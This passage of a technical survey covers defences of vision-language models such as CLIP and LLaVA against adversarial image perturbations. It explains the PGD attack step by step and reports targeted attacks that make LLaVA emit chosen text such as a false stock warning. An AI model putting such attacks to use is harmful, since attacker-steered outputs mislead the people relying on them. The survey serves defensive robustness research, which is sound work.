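The test used new distortions, but the gains tended to be largest where these resembled the training alteration. Overlays, which change appearance, helped most with sensor noise. Shifts helped GR00T most with camera position, adding 19 points, but helped π0.5 slightly more with sensor noise (14 points) than with camera position (12 points). On both models, combining overlays and shifts did worse than using the better one alone. Grooten and Vanschoren recommend choosing the alteration that resembles the model's weakest category, which requires the developer to know in advance what will go wrong.

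They trained each setting only once, because training is expensive. Evaluating the same trained model twice changed the average by 0.06 points for π0.5 and 1.8 for GR00T, but this doesn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. The collapses are too large and consistent to be chance, but a second training run could well change the ranking of the alterations.

Reinforcement learning on clean images did more for robustness than the alterations did. It raised π0.5's average on LIBERO-Plus from 56.7% to 73.9%, and GR00T's from 27.0% to 66.0%. Part of this gain is general competence, since success on the training tasks also rose, from 78.8% to 93.2% for π0.5 and from 42.0% to 95.4% for GR00T. The critic-only method also takes more compute, because every training step runs the VLM twice, once on the clean image and once on the altered one.

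## Pixel changes chosen by an attacker: adversarial fine-tuning of a trained encoder

An attacker who can compute the model's gradients can cause more errors than blur or noise do, with smaller changes, because the gradients show how to alter each pixel to make an error more likely. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder on 14 classification datasets. Its average accuracy was 62.0% on unaltered images and 0.05% when the attacker could change each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

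The usual defence is adversarial fine-tuning, in which developers train an already trained CLIP model further on attacked images, updating the image encoder so that the attacks fail more often. This takes far less compute than attacking images throughout pretraining, as ΔCLIP does (see the next section). Adversarial fine-tuning is a training-centric method, but much of the improvement in several recent versions comes from better text, which is a data-centric change.

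### How the attack works

Let $x$ be an image with the correct answer $y$. The attacker wants a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss $\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$ as large as possible while changing no colour value by more than $\varepsilon$. The standard way to approximate it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Start with $\delta$ at zero or at a small random value.
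2. Run the model on $x+\delta$ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any change larger than $\varepsilon$. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. "PGD-10" means ten repetitions.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\Big)$$

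Changing each pixel value by a few steps out of 255 is enough because the effects add up over many values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss for value $i$, and each value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the strongest attack raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. Random noise of the same size raises the loss through some values and lowers it through others, so most of its effect cancels out.

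### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the usual training objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

At each training step, PGD approximates the inner maximum for the current weights, and the optimiser then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Each PGD iteration needs another forward and backward pass through the model, so some studies use only two or three iterations during training.

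The choice of $\varepsilon$ strongly affects both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at several values and tested each model at the value it was trained on. With their own method, described below, the model trained at 1/255 averaged 62.1% on clean images and 42.7% under attack, while the one trained at 4/255 averaged 38.8% and 14.7%. Training against the larger perturbation therefore gave clean accuracy 23 points lower, and most attacks still succeeded. Training at a small $\varepsilon$ gives less protection against larger perturbations. Under a PGD attack at 4/255, the 1/255 model kept only 9.9% accuracy, about half the 19.0% of the model trained at 4/255.

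### Why the test must use a strong attack

A defence can make PGD fail without making the model robust. If the training flattens or scrambles the gradients, PGD moves the pixels in directions that don't help the attack, even though damaging perturbations still exist. So most researchers also report results under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that adjusts its own step sizes and includes one attack that uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model gets it right under all four.

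Measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. Xing and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR, a 2024 method that uses class names to guide the encoder's attention, on ImageNet and attacked it at 1/255. It outperformed the other earlier methods they tested under two common attacks, with 37.9% accuracy under PGD-10 and 38.2% under C&W, but its accuracy was only 0.07% under AutoAttack.

### TeCoA and FARE

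Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP began with TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2022. They trained the image encoder on ImageNet with class names as targets. Let $t_k$ be the text vector of "a photo of a {class $k$}". Leaving out the temperature, the loss on an attacked image $x'$ of class $y$ is

$$\ell_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x'),t_y)\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x'),t_k)\big)}$$

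The attack lowers the probability of the correct class name, and the training raises it again. This protects the distinctions between ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But all photographs of a given dog breed have the same target, so the loss does not preserve other information in the image, such as the setting or the make of a car in the background.

Schlarmann and colleagues introduced FARE in 2024 to avoid this. FARE uses no text or labels. Its target is the vector that the original encoder $f_0$ gives the unaltered image:

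$$\ell_{\text{FARE}} = \big\|f_\theta(x') - f_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

For any text vector $t$ of length one, the score $f_\theta(x')\cdot t$ can differ from the original score $f_0(x)\cdot t$ by at most the distance between the two image vectors. A small FARE loss therefore keeps an attacked image's score with any text close to the original score. It also keeps the vectors of clean images close to the original ones, because $\delta = 0$ is a permitted perturbation. A language model trained on the original CLIP's vectors should then still work with the new encoder.

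The drawback of FARE is that its loss treats all movements of the vector as equally harmful. It penalizes movements that don't affect how well any text matches, as well as those that change which text matches best.

### Captions as targets

QT-AFT combines FARE's loss with detailed captions. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, had the VLM InternVL-2.5-8B describe every ImageNet training image in about 50 words. If $c_i$ is the text vector of image $i$'s caption, the loss for that image is

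$$\ell_i = \big\|f_\theta(x'_i)-f_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2 \;-\; \lambda\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x'_i),c_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x'_i),c_j)/\tau\big)}$$

with $\lambda = 10$. The first term is FARE's, and the second is CLIP's contrastive loss from images to captions. Both the attack and the training use the sum, so the attack pushes an image away from its whole description and not only from its class name.

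They trained CLIP ViT-B/16 for two epochs with PGD-10 at 4/255, then tested it with AutoAttack at the same strength on ImageNet and 16 other datasets:

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 32.8 | 43.3 | 21.8 |
| FARE | 20.0 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| FARE plus TeCoA's loss | 26.9 | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| QT-AFT | 19.6 | 51.6 | 25.8 |

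TeCoA is by far the most robust on the dataset it was trained on, but it lost much of CLIP's ability to recognise other subjects. In a test of car models, it correctly classified 12.6% of the clean images, compared with 39.5% for FARE.

Adding class names to FARE raised average robust accuracy on the other datasets by 0.9 points. Replacing the class names with captions added another 2.5 points. The switch to captions changed the form of the loss as well as the data, because the model now chose among the captions in a batch rather than among 1,000 classes. Results from Xing and colleagues, discussed below, suggest that the form of the loss contributed little to the gain.

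It is less clear what makes the captions useful. Waseda and colleagues conclude that adjectives and adverbs help, because removing them lowered average robust accuracy from 25.8% to 24.3%. But captions cut down to their nouns, which also have no adjectives or adverbs, scored 25.6%. Removing the nouns lowered the average to 23.2% but raised the score on a texture dataset from 14.6% to 20.8%. The published percentages for these models on that dataset are all consistent with a sample of 96 images, so the increase may amount to six more images classified correctly.

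With the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT had higher average clean accuracy than FARE across 12 datasets (57.2% against 54.5%) but slightly lower robust accuracy (24.7% against 25.5%). The lower robust accuracy is due to one dataset, PCAM, a two-way medical classification task. FARE scored 48.0% on PCAM both with and without the attack, which suggests that it assigns nearly every image to the same class. Without PCAM, QT-AFT has higher average robust accuracy than FARE (24.3% against 23.5%).

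### Returning to the pretraining recipe

*Finetune Like You Pretrain*, released in April 2026, most clearly separates the choice of data from the choice of loss. Xing and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on a labelled dataset departs too far from how CLIP was originally trained. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses CLIP's own contrastive loss on one million image-text pairs from the web collection LAION-400M, with attacked images in place of clean ones. Because this loss compares examples within a batch, PGD perturbs all 256 images in the batch jointly. The text encoder stays frozen.

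Web captions are noisy, and an attack based on them can push an image's vector far from where it began. The full version of AdvFLYP therefore adds two penalties, one on how far the attacked image's vector moves and one on how much its match probabilities over the captions in the batch change. Each penalty compares the attacked image under the fine-tuned encoder with the same attacked image under the original encoder and with the clean image under the fine-tuned encoder.

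All the models below are CLIP ViT-B/32, trained with two PGD steps at 1/255. The results are averages over 14 datasets that do not include ImageNet, with AutoAttack at 1/255:

| Images and text | Loss | Both penalties | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, class names | TeCoA | No | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| ImageNet, class names | Contrastive | No | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Web pairs | Contrastive | No | 54.3 | 34.9 |
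| ImageNet, class names | TeCoA | Yes | 54.2 | 33.9 |
| ImageNet, generated captions | Contrastive | Yes | not given | 36.9 |
| Web pairs | Contrastive | Yes | 55.8 | 37.7 |

Switching from TeCoA's loss to the contrastive loss without changing the data lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Changing the data as well raised it to 34.9%. In the runs with both penalties, captions for the ImageNet images added 3.0 points over class names, and web pairs added only 0.8 more. Richer text therefore seems to account for most of the gain from changing the data, although a contrastive loss is needed to make use of it. The penalties, which are training-centric, added 2.8 points to the web-trained model and 1.7 to TeCoA.

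This is nearly the reverse of what Fang and colleagues found for changes of style, where different images mattered and captions did not. The two results are compatible because Fang and colleagues used text only to train the encoder on clean images, while in adversarial fine-tuning the text also determines which perturbations the model is trained on. An attack based on a caption targets many properties of the image instead of the single one given by a class name.

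The choice of images mattered more for clean accuracy. Even without attacks, fine-tuning on 100,000 ImageNet images lowered CLIP's average on the 14 datasets from 62.0% to 60.5%, while fine-tuning on 100,000 web pairs left it at 62.1%. Some of the clean accuracy that earlier methods lost was therefore probably due to ImageNet and not to the attacks. But training on web data gave lower accuracy on ImageNet itself. Under attack, the full version of AdvFLYP kept 29.5% accuracy there, while PMG-AFT, a version of TeCoA with a penalty on changed probabilities, kept 37.2%. A developer who cares only about ImageNet's classes would get better results by training with its labels.

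AdvFLYP also gives little protection against attacks stronger than those it was trained on. At an attack strength of 4/255, the version without penalties had 4.2% accuracy under AutoAttack and the full version had 4.0%.

### Richer descriptions of each class

SAFT adds detail to the class descriptions rather than to individual images. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) noticed that attacks tuned to "a photo of a {label}" may depend on that exact wording. In their test on images from six animal classes, every attack lowered the image's match with the standard sentence, but only 64.8% lowered its match with descriptions written by a language model.

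Their method has a language model describe each class, for instance by its shape or habits. It keeps the five descriptions whose text vectors lie closest to that of the class name, which is meant to filter out invented details. The attack then minimises the average match between the image and all five:

$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\ -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t_y^{(k)}\big)$$

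Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 of ImageNet's classes, using two PGD steps at 1/255. SAFT takes its training loss from TGA-ZSR, so comparing the two roughly shows what the descriptions add. Averaged over 15 other datasets, clean accuracy was 55.3% for SAFT and 54.6% for TGA-ZSR. Under PGD-100, SAFT scored 35.4% and TGA-ZSR 31.5%, a lead of 3.9 points. Under AutoAttack, the scores were 30.1% and 28.9%, a lead of 1.2 points. The PGD average varied between runs with a standard deviation of about one point, so the AutoAttack lead could be due to chance.

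The starting point is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured 28.9% accuracy for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack, while Xing and colleagues measured 0.07% at the same attack strength and with the same encoder. The training data differed, but it isn't obvious why training on ImageNet instead of Tiny-ImageNet would remove nearly all the robustness. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the benefit of SAFT's descriptions is less certain than the benefit of captions in the two previous studies.

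### Attacks on broader categories

Dong and colleagues add a different kind of text, the broader categories to which a class belongs. For example, a kit fox is also a fox, a canine and a carnivore. They found that models trained with TeCoA or FARE resist attacks aimed at the class better than attacks aimed at its parent category, and that attacks on the parent category often make the model get the class wrong too.

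Their method trains against attacks on several levels at once. With $L = 5$ levels above the class itself, the attack maximises

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L}\Big(1-\frac{l}{L+1}\Big)\,\ell_l$$

where $\ell_l$ is the classification loss at level $l$. The class has a weight of 1, its parent 5/6 and the broadest category 1/6. For ImageNet, the categories come from WordNet, an existing dictionary of word relations. The method places the vectors in hyperbolic space, where distances grow rapidly towards the edge. This leaves room for a branching tree, with general categories near the centre and specific ones further out.

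The ViT-B/32 model, trained on ImageNet at 1/255, averaged 62.1% accuracy on clean images and 42.7% under AutoAttack over 15 datasets, including ImageNet. FARE averaged 59.7% and 37.2%, and TeCoA 52.6% and 37.6%. The gain over FARE may not come from the hierarchy alone, because the method also perturbs the text and updates the last layer of the text encoder. AoS, a 2025 method that uses far more augmentation of images and text, achieved almost the same result as this method's elaborate loss (61.7% and 42.2%).

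Such numbers cannot be compared across papers. FARE's robust accuracy at 1/255 is 37.2% in this study and 21.0% in Xing and colleagues' study, although both used ViT-B/32 and ImageNet. Their test sets differ slightly, but not enough to explain a 16-point gap. The two studies probably trained FARE differently, so a method's lead over FARE may partly reflect how well the researchers trained FARE.

### Several captions and images for each example

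A photograph has many correct captions, and a caption fits many photographs. Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024), in *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, tested whether adversarial training benefits from this variety. Their method, MAT, attacks the caption by replacing one word and then attacks the image with two PGD steps at 2/255. (A later section covers the robustness of text encoders.)

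They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, and measured how often the model ranked a correct caption first:

| Fine-tuning | Clean | Image attacked | Image and text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 11.9 | 0.6 |
| FARE | 75.9 | 69.7 | 27.1 |
| TeCoA, adapted to captions | 83.1 | 77.7 | 27.5 |
| MAT | 83.7 | 77.4 | 37.5 |
| MAT with four more human captions per image | 85.7 | 82.0 | 45.6 |

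The extra captions improved robustness to image-only attacks by 4.6 points and also raised clean accuracy. Attacking the text during training did not help against these attacks.

Other kinds of added data helped less. Captions from a VLM raised accuracy under the combined attack by 2.8 points, compared with 8.1 for human captions, and random distortions of the images lowered it by 1.9 points. Waseda and colleagues found that useful additions keep the image and text matched, differ from the existing examples, and still resemble the original data overall. Images generated from a caption alone are varied, but they look unlike the original photographs and brought almost no gain. Images generated by editing the original photograph worked better, though adding more than two per example could reduce the benefit.

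More captions also mean more data, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison on 30,000 pairs from COCO, another set of captioned photographs. They added 60,000 edited images and 60,000 human captions in two ways, either as separate pairs or as alternatives for the original examples:

| Training data | Clean | Image attacked | Image and text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 original pairs | 45.0 | 41.0 | 10.8 |
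| Additions as separate pairs | 50.2 | 46.4 | 15.5 |
| Additions as alternatives | 54.6 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| 90,000 original pairs | 53.9 | 50.0 | 16.1 |

Under the image attack, the added data accounts for 5.4 of the 8.3 points gained and the pairing for the other 2.9. The result nearly matches training on three times as many original pairs. Text again mattered more than images. Replacing the human captions with random word edits lowered accuracy under the image attack from 49.3% to 45.3%, while replacing the edited images with simple distortions lowered it only to 48.8%.

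### Changing only the first layers

Fine-tuning usually updates the whole image encoder, but most of the robustness may come from its first layers. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the parts of an ordinary CLIP encoder one by one with those of a FARE-trained encoder. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, the original encoder's robustness score under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 0%. Replacing only the layer that turns patches into vectors raised it to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little.

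They identified two mechanisms. First, the new patch layer responds more strongly to broad shapes and less to fine detail, where small perturbations have most of their effect. Second, the output of the first attention module depends little on the content of the image. Its outputs for 500 random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its output for a blank white one, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP. The module concentrates on bright, empty regions that a small perturbation barely changes, and later layers process edges and textures instead.

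The deeper layers seem to cause much of the harm. On Flowers102, a dataset FARE did not train on, both clean and robust accuracy fell as Nie and colleagues swapped in more of the FARE-trained layers. They attribute this to the deeper layers adapting too closely to ImageNet, which is consistent with Xing and colleagues' finding that clean accuracy dropped after fine-tuning on ImageNet without attacks.

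Their method, R-Adapt, therefore freezes all of CLIP's weights and makes two additions at the start of the network. A Gaussian filter smooths the image slightly, and a fixed component in the first transformer block imitates the attention pattern of a robust model. Developers can obtain this component in three ways:

- from the original CLIP, by running it on a white image, with no training
- from a model that has already undergone adversarial fine-tuning
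- by optimising it on about 2,000 attacked images.

Nie and colleagues report that R-Adapt outperforms FARE by 10.8 points in clean accuracy and 4.4 points in robust accuracy across 16 classification datasets, with 1/640 as many training images. Neither gain can come from better captions or more varied images, so R-Adapt is the strongest evidence here for a purely training-centric improvement. But R-Adapt adds filters and fixed attention patterns, which can weaken an attack simply by interfering with its gradients, so the results are convincing only to the extent that the attacks account for both.

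## Adversarial training on web-scale data

Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a pretrained CLIP encoder and usually trains it on about a million images. The alternative is to attack the images throughout pretraining, on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs or more. Few groups have tried this, because generating the attacks often adds 5 to 10 times the compute of ordinary training. These experiments mostly use familiar attacks and losses, so they mainly show how much a training-centric method gains from far more data.

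### AdvXL: cheaper attacks on more images

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues) introduced AdvXL, a two-stage recipe that makes adversarial training on web-scale data computationally feasible. The first stage is long but uses little compute per image, because it shrinks images to 112 by 112 pixels and attacks them with a single PGD step. The second, shorter stage uses 224 by 224 pixels and three PGD steps.

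For a ViT-B/16 classifier trained on ImageNet, using small images in the first stage cut that stage's compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Two or three attack steps in that stage worked no better than one. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

Web images have captions instead of class labels, so for these AdvXL uses CLIP's contrastive loss with a frozen text encoder. The resulting encoder then goes through adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. The table gives ImageNet accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255:

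| Encoder | Main training set | Images processed in first stage | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (1.3 million) | 256 million | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 256 million | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2 | 58.3 |
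| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Two of the ViT-L/16 rows isolate the effect of the data. Replacing ImageNet with ImageNet-21K, which is ten times as large, while processing the same number of images added a modest 1.4 points of robust accuracy. The larger dataset also made other changes more useful. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added 0.2 points on ImageNet and 2.2 on ImageNet-21K. Training for longer on ImageNet alone brought diminishing gains, whereas tripling the length of the first stage on ImageNet-21K added 2.2 points. The step to LAION-400M changed the data, the loss and the length of training together, so its 3.9-point gain cannot be attributed to any one of them.

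Which architecture was more robust also depended on scale. On ImageNet, a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) beat a ViT of similar size by 1.7 points under attack. With larger versions of both and LAION-400M added to the training data, the ViT led by 3.7 points.

AdvXL's largest model, a ViT-g/14 with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model. The last stages of training used ImageNet's labels, so this isn't zero-shot accuracy.

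### ΔCLIP

Some of the same researchers then trained ΔCLIP, a robust CLIP model for zero-shot use, without any ImageNet fine-tuning (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Double Visual Defense*). Its image encoder is a ViT-H/14, trained from scratch on DataComp-1B, a web collection of about 1.3 billion image-text pairs. Half of the captions are the original web text, and half are synthetic, taken from an existing recaptioned version of the dataset.

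The text encoder learns from clean data and then stays frozen. The image encoder trains on attacked images with CLIP's contrastive loss, as in AdvFLYP. The attack makes images match the wrong captions in the batch, and training restores the right matches. Wang and colleagues also add a captioning loss, which trains the model to write each caption one token at a time.

Training has three stages:

| Stage | Image width | PGD steps | ε | Images processed |
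|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

As in AdvXL, nearly nine tenths of the images go through the cheapest stage. (A later section works out the compute.)

Wang and colleagues compared ΔCLIP with versions of TeCoA and FARE trained at 4/255. Both are OpenAI CLIP models with a ViT-L/14 encoder, fine-tuned on ImageNet, TeCoA towards class names and FARE towards the original image vectors. The attacks were two 100-step attacks from AutoAttack at 4/255, on 1,000 images per dataset. The first column gives the accuracy of the original CLIP ViT-L/14 on clean images:

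| Test | CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, attacked | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 74.9 | 42.5 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 74.8 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 19.8 | 3.0 | 23.7 | 2.6 | 46.1 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 54.2 | 34.3 | 56.7 | 30.9 | 68.3 | 57.4 |
| Car models | 77.9 | 37.8 | 8.5 | 63.8 | 12.7 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
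| Satellite images | 62.6 | 22.5 | 6.5 | 18.2 | 11.1 | 37.8 | 5.0 |

ΔCLIP leads the two fine-tuned models by 17.5 points or more on attacked ImageNet images, even though they trained on ImageNet and it did not. On images of car models, its lead is about 75 points. On satellite images, however, ΔCLIP is less robust than either fine-tuned model, perhaps because web collections contain few such images.

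ΔCLIP's lower accuracy on clean ImageNet-A may come from its pretraining data rather than from adversarial training. It scores 46.1%, compared with 70.8% for the original CLIP, but OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-400M without any attacks, scores 46.5%. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's private training data tends to give high scores on this test. A difference in pretraining data can't explain the drop for TeCoA and FARE, since both started from OpenAI's model and lost about 50 points in fine-tuning.

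### What the comparison leaves open

ΔCLIP differs from FARE in several ways besides the source of its images. Its encoder has about twice as many parameters (632 million against 304 million) and takes images 336 pixels wide instead of 224. Its training also uses synthetic captions, an additional captioning loss and a final stage with perturbations of up to 8/255. ΔCLIP processed about 5.8 billion attacked images during training, compared with about 2.6 million in FARE's two passes through ImageNet. Wang and colleagues report no ablation that separates the effects of these factors. They say only that the captioning loss helped in early experiments.

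Models fine-tuned on ImageNet may overfit to it because it lacks diversity, but results from Xing and colleagues suggest that this is only part of the explanation. On clean images from ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, the original CLIP ViT-B/32 averaged 41.9% accuracy, compared with 32.7% for PMG-AFT, which was fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 33.3% for AdvFLYP, which was fine-tuned on a million web pairs. Web images therefore prevented very little of the loss at that scale. AdvFLYP improved steadily as Xing and colleagues added more web pairs, so the amount of data probably matters as well as its variety.

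*Double Visual Defense* does not compare its encoders with others of equal size. Such a comparison would be possible, since *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes fine-tuning ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 with FARE's method, although at a perturbation radius of 2/255. The best available control comes instead from work on models that generate text answers.

### Choosing an encoder for an answering model

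Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, put AdvXL's ViT-H and ViT-G encoders into LLaVA and trained the connecting layers and the language model around them. Such training is expensive, so they first used a cheap test to predict which robust encoders would work:

1. Freeze the robust encoder $\phi_r$ and CLIP's own image encoder $\phi_c$.
2. Train one matrix $W$ on ImageNet images to translate the robust encoder's vectors into CLIP's, by minimising the average squared distance between $W\phi_r(x)$ and $\phi_c(x)$ over the images $x$ in each batch.
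3. Classify images from several datasets by comparing $W\phi_r(x)$ with CLIP's text vectors, while attacking the images with PGD-10 at 1/255.

A high score means a linear map is enough to connect the encoder's vectors to language without losing their robustness. LLaVA also connects its encoder to the language model through a small trained network, so the test is a plausible stand-in for the full training.

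The two AdvXL encoders scored between 40% and 85%, depending on the dataset. A ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-101 adversarially trained only on ImageNet stayed below 60% on every dataset. Results from the full models confirmed this. A follow-up published in June, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), compared more encoders inside LLaVA, including AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, which went through AdvXL's web-scale pretraining but not its ImageNet fine-tuning.

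The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four sets of questions. Captions receive a CIDEr score, which measures how closely they match human captions and can exceed 100. The attack, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, targets several reference answers in turn, then runs again at higher numerical precision on the images where it has not yet succeeded.

| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
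|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet alone | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| FARE ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L (ViT-L/14) | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L have the same encoder size, and Malik and colleagues retrained FARE at 336 pixels to match the resolution. AdvXLCLIP-L, which was pretrained on web-scale data, still scored about three times as high on attacked captions, a gain of more than 28 points. AdvXLCLIP-H, with roughly twice as many parameters, averaged 44.2, less than 3 points above AdvXLCLIP-L. Encoder size and resolution therefore explain little of AdvXLCLIP's lead over FARE, and probably little of ΔCLIP's. These leads could instead come from the amount and variety of the data, the loss, or training from scratch. Malik and colleagues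 also describe FARE as a plug-in replacement for CLIP, so the language model paired with it may have had less chance to adapt.

The same comparison gives a fairer estimate of how much performance a model loses on clean images when it is made robust. Wang and colleagues describe this loss as "little-to-no" for their models, but they compare ΔCLIP with a CLIP encoder half its size. At equal size, AdvXLCLIP-L scores about 4 points lower than CLIP on captioning clean images and 3 points lower on answering questions about them.

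ImageNet fine-tuning hurt performance here too. AdvXL's ViT-H, which was fine-tuned on ImageNet, scored 21.0% on questions about text in clean images, compared with 42.3% for AdvXLCLIP-H, which was not fine-tuned. The fine-tuned encoder also scored 11 points lower on captioning under attack.

In the 2026 study, Malik and colleagues conclude that pretraining on images with text is critical and that scale alone isn't enough. Their evidence about scale is weak because the ViT-B/16 in their table, which trained without captions, is also small and learned from about a thousandth as many images. A proper test would need an encoder trained on a web-scale collection without captions. The alignment test has only separated clearly good encoders from clearly bad ones, and they report no result on it for AdvXLCLIP-L, the encoder they eventually chose.

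### Why staying close to CLIP limits robustness

Malik and colleagues argue that training FARE to match CLIP's original vectors limits its robustness. Suppose the original CLIP tells two breeds of cat apart mainly by the fine texture of their fur, and an attacker can erase that texture within the pixel limit. FARE's target vector still depends on the texture, so no encoder can reliably recover that vector from the attacked image. An encoder without that target can learn to use the shape of the head instead, and the language model then learns to work with the new vectors.

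Dropping the tie to CLIP isn't enough by itself, however. The ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet has no such tie, and it did worse than FARE on both captioning and question answering. None of these studies trained with FARE's loss at web scale, so its apparent limit may come partly from its short training on ImageNet.

Keeping the original CLIP as a second encoder improves clean performance but loses most of the robustness, because an attacker needs to fool only the weaker encoder. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both CLIP and AdvXL's ViT-G. Compared with using ViT-G alone, the clean score on COCO captions rose from 110.4 to 125.9, but the score under a 4/255 attack fell from 93.2 to 18.1.

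### Attacking images during instruction tuning

A robust encoder protects only one part of an answering model. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues added a second defence during instruction tuning, the stage in which LLaVA learns from conversations and questions about images. The attack changes the image so that the model predicts the wrong next token, and training restores the right one:

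$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\ -\sum_{t}\log p_\phi\big(y_t \mid x+\delta,\,y_{<t}\big)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the weights of the whole model and $y_t$ for the tokens of the reference answer. They call LLaVA with the ΔCLIP encoder ΔLLaVA, and the version with adversarial instruction tuning Δ²LLaVA. These are accuracies on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs:

| Model | Clean | Attacked at 4/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
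|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 4/255 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 8/255 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Most of the robustness comes from the encoder. Against attacks at 4/255, replacing FARE with ΔCLIP added 29 points, and the best instruction tuning added another 5. Instruction tuning helps more against stronger attacks, adding 11 points at 8/255, but the model tuned at that strength lost 5 points on clean images.

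It made a larger difference when the attacker wanted a particular output, such as a false warning to sell stocks. Wang and colleagues tried six target texts on ten images each, at 16/255. The attack succeeded in 65% of cases against LLaVA with FARE, 55% against ΔLLaVA and 3.3% (two cases) against Δ²LLaVA tuned at 8/255. At this attack strength, the perturbations computed against the Δ²LLaVA models seemed to contain visible fragments of the target text. The attack succeeded in only 27% of cases against LLaVA with TeCoA, but this is partly because that model tends to give answers unrelated to the picture, so a failed attack doesn't mean that it answered correctly.

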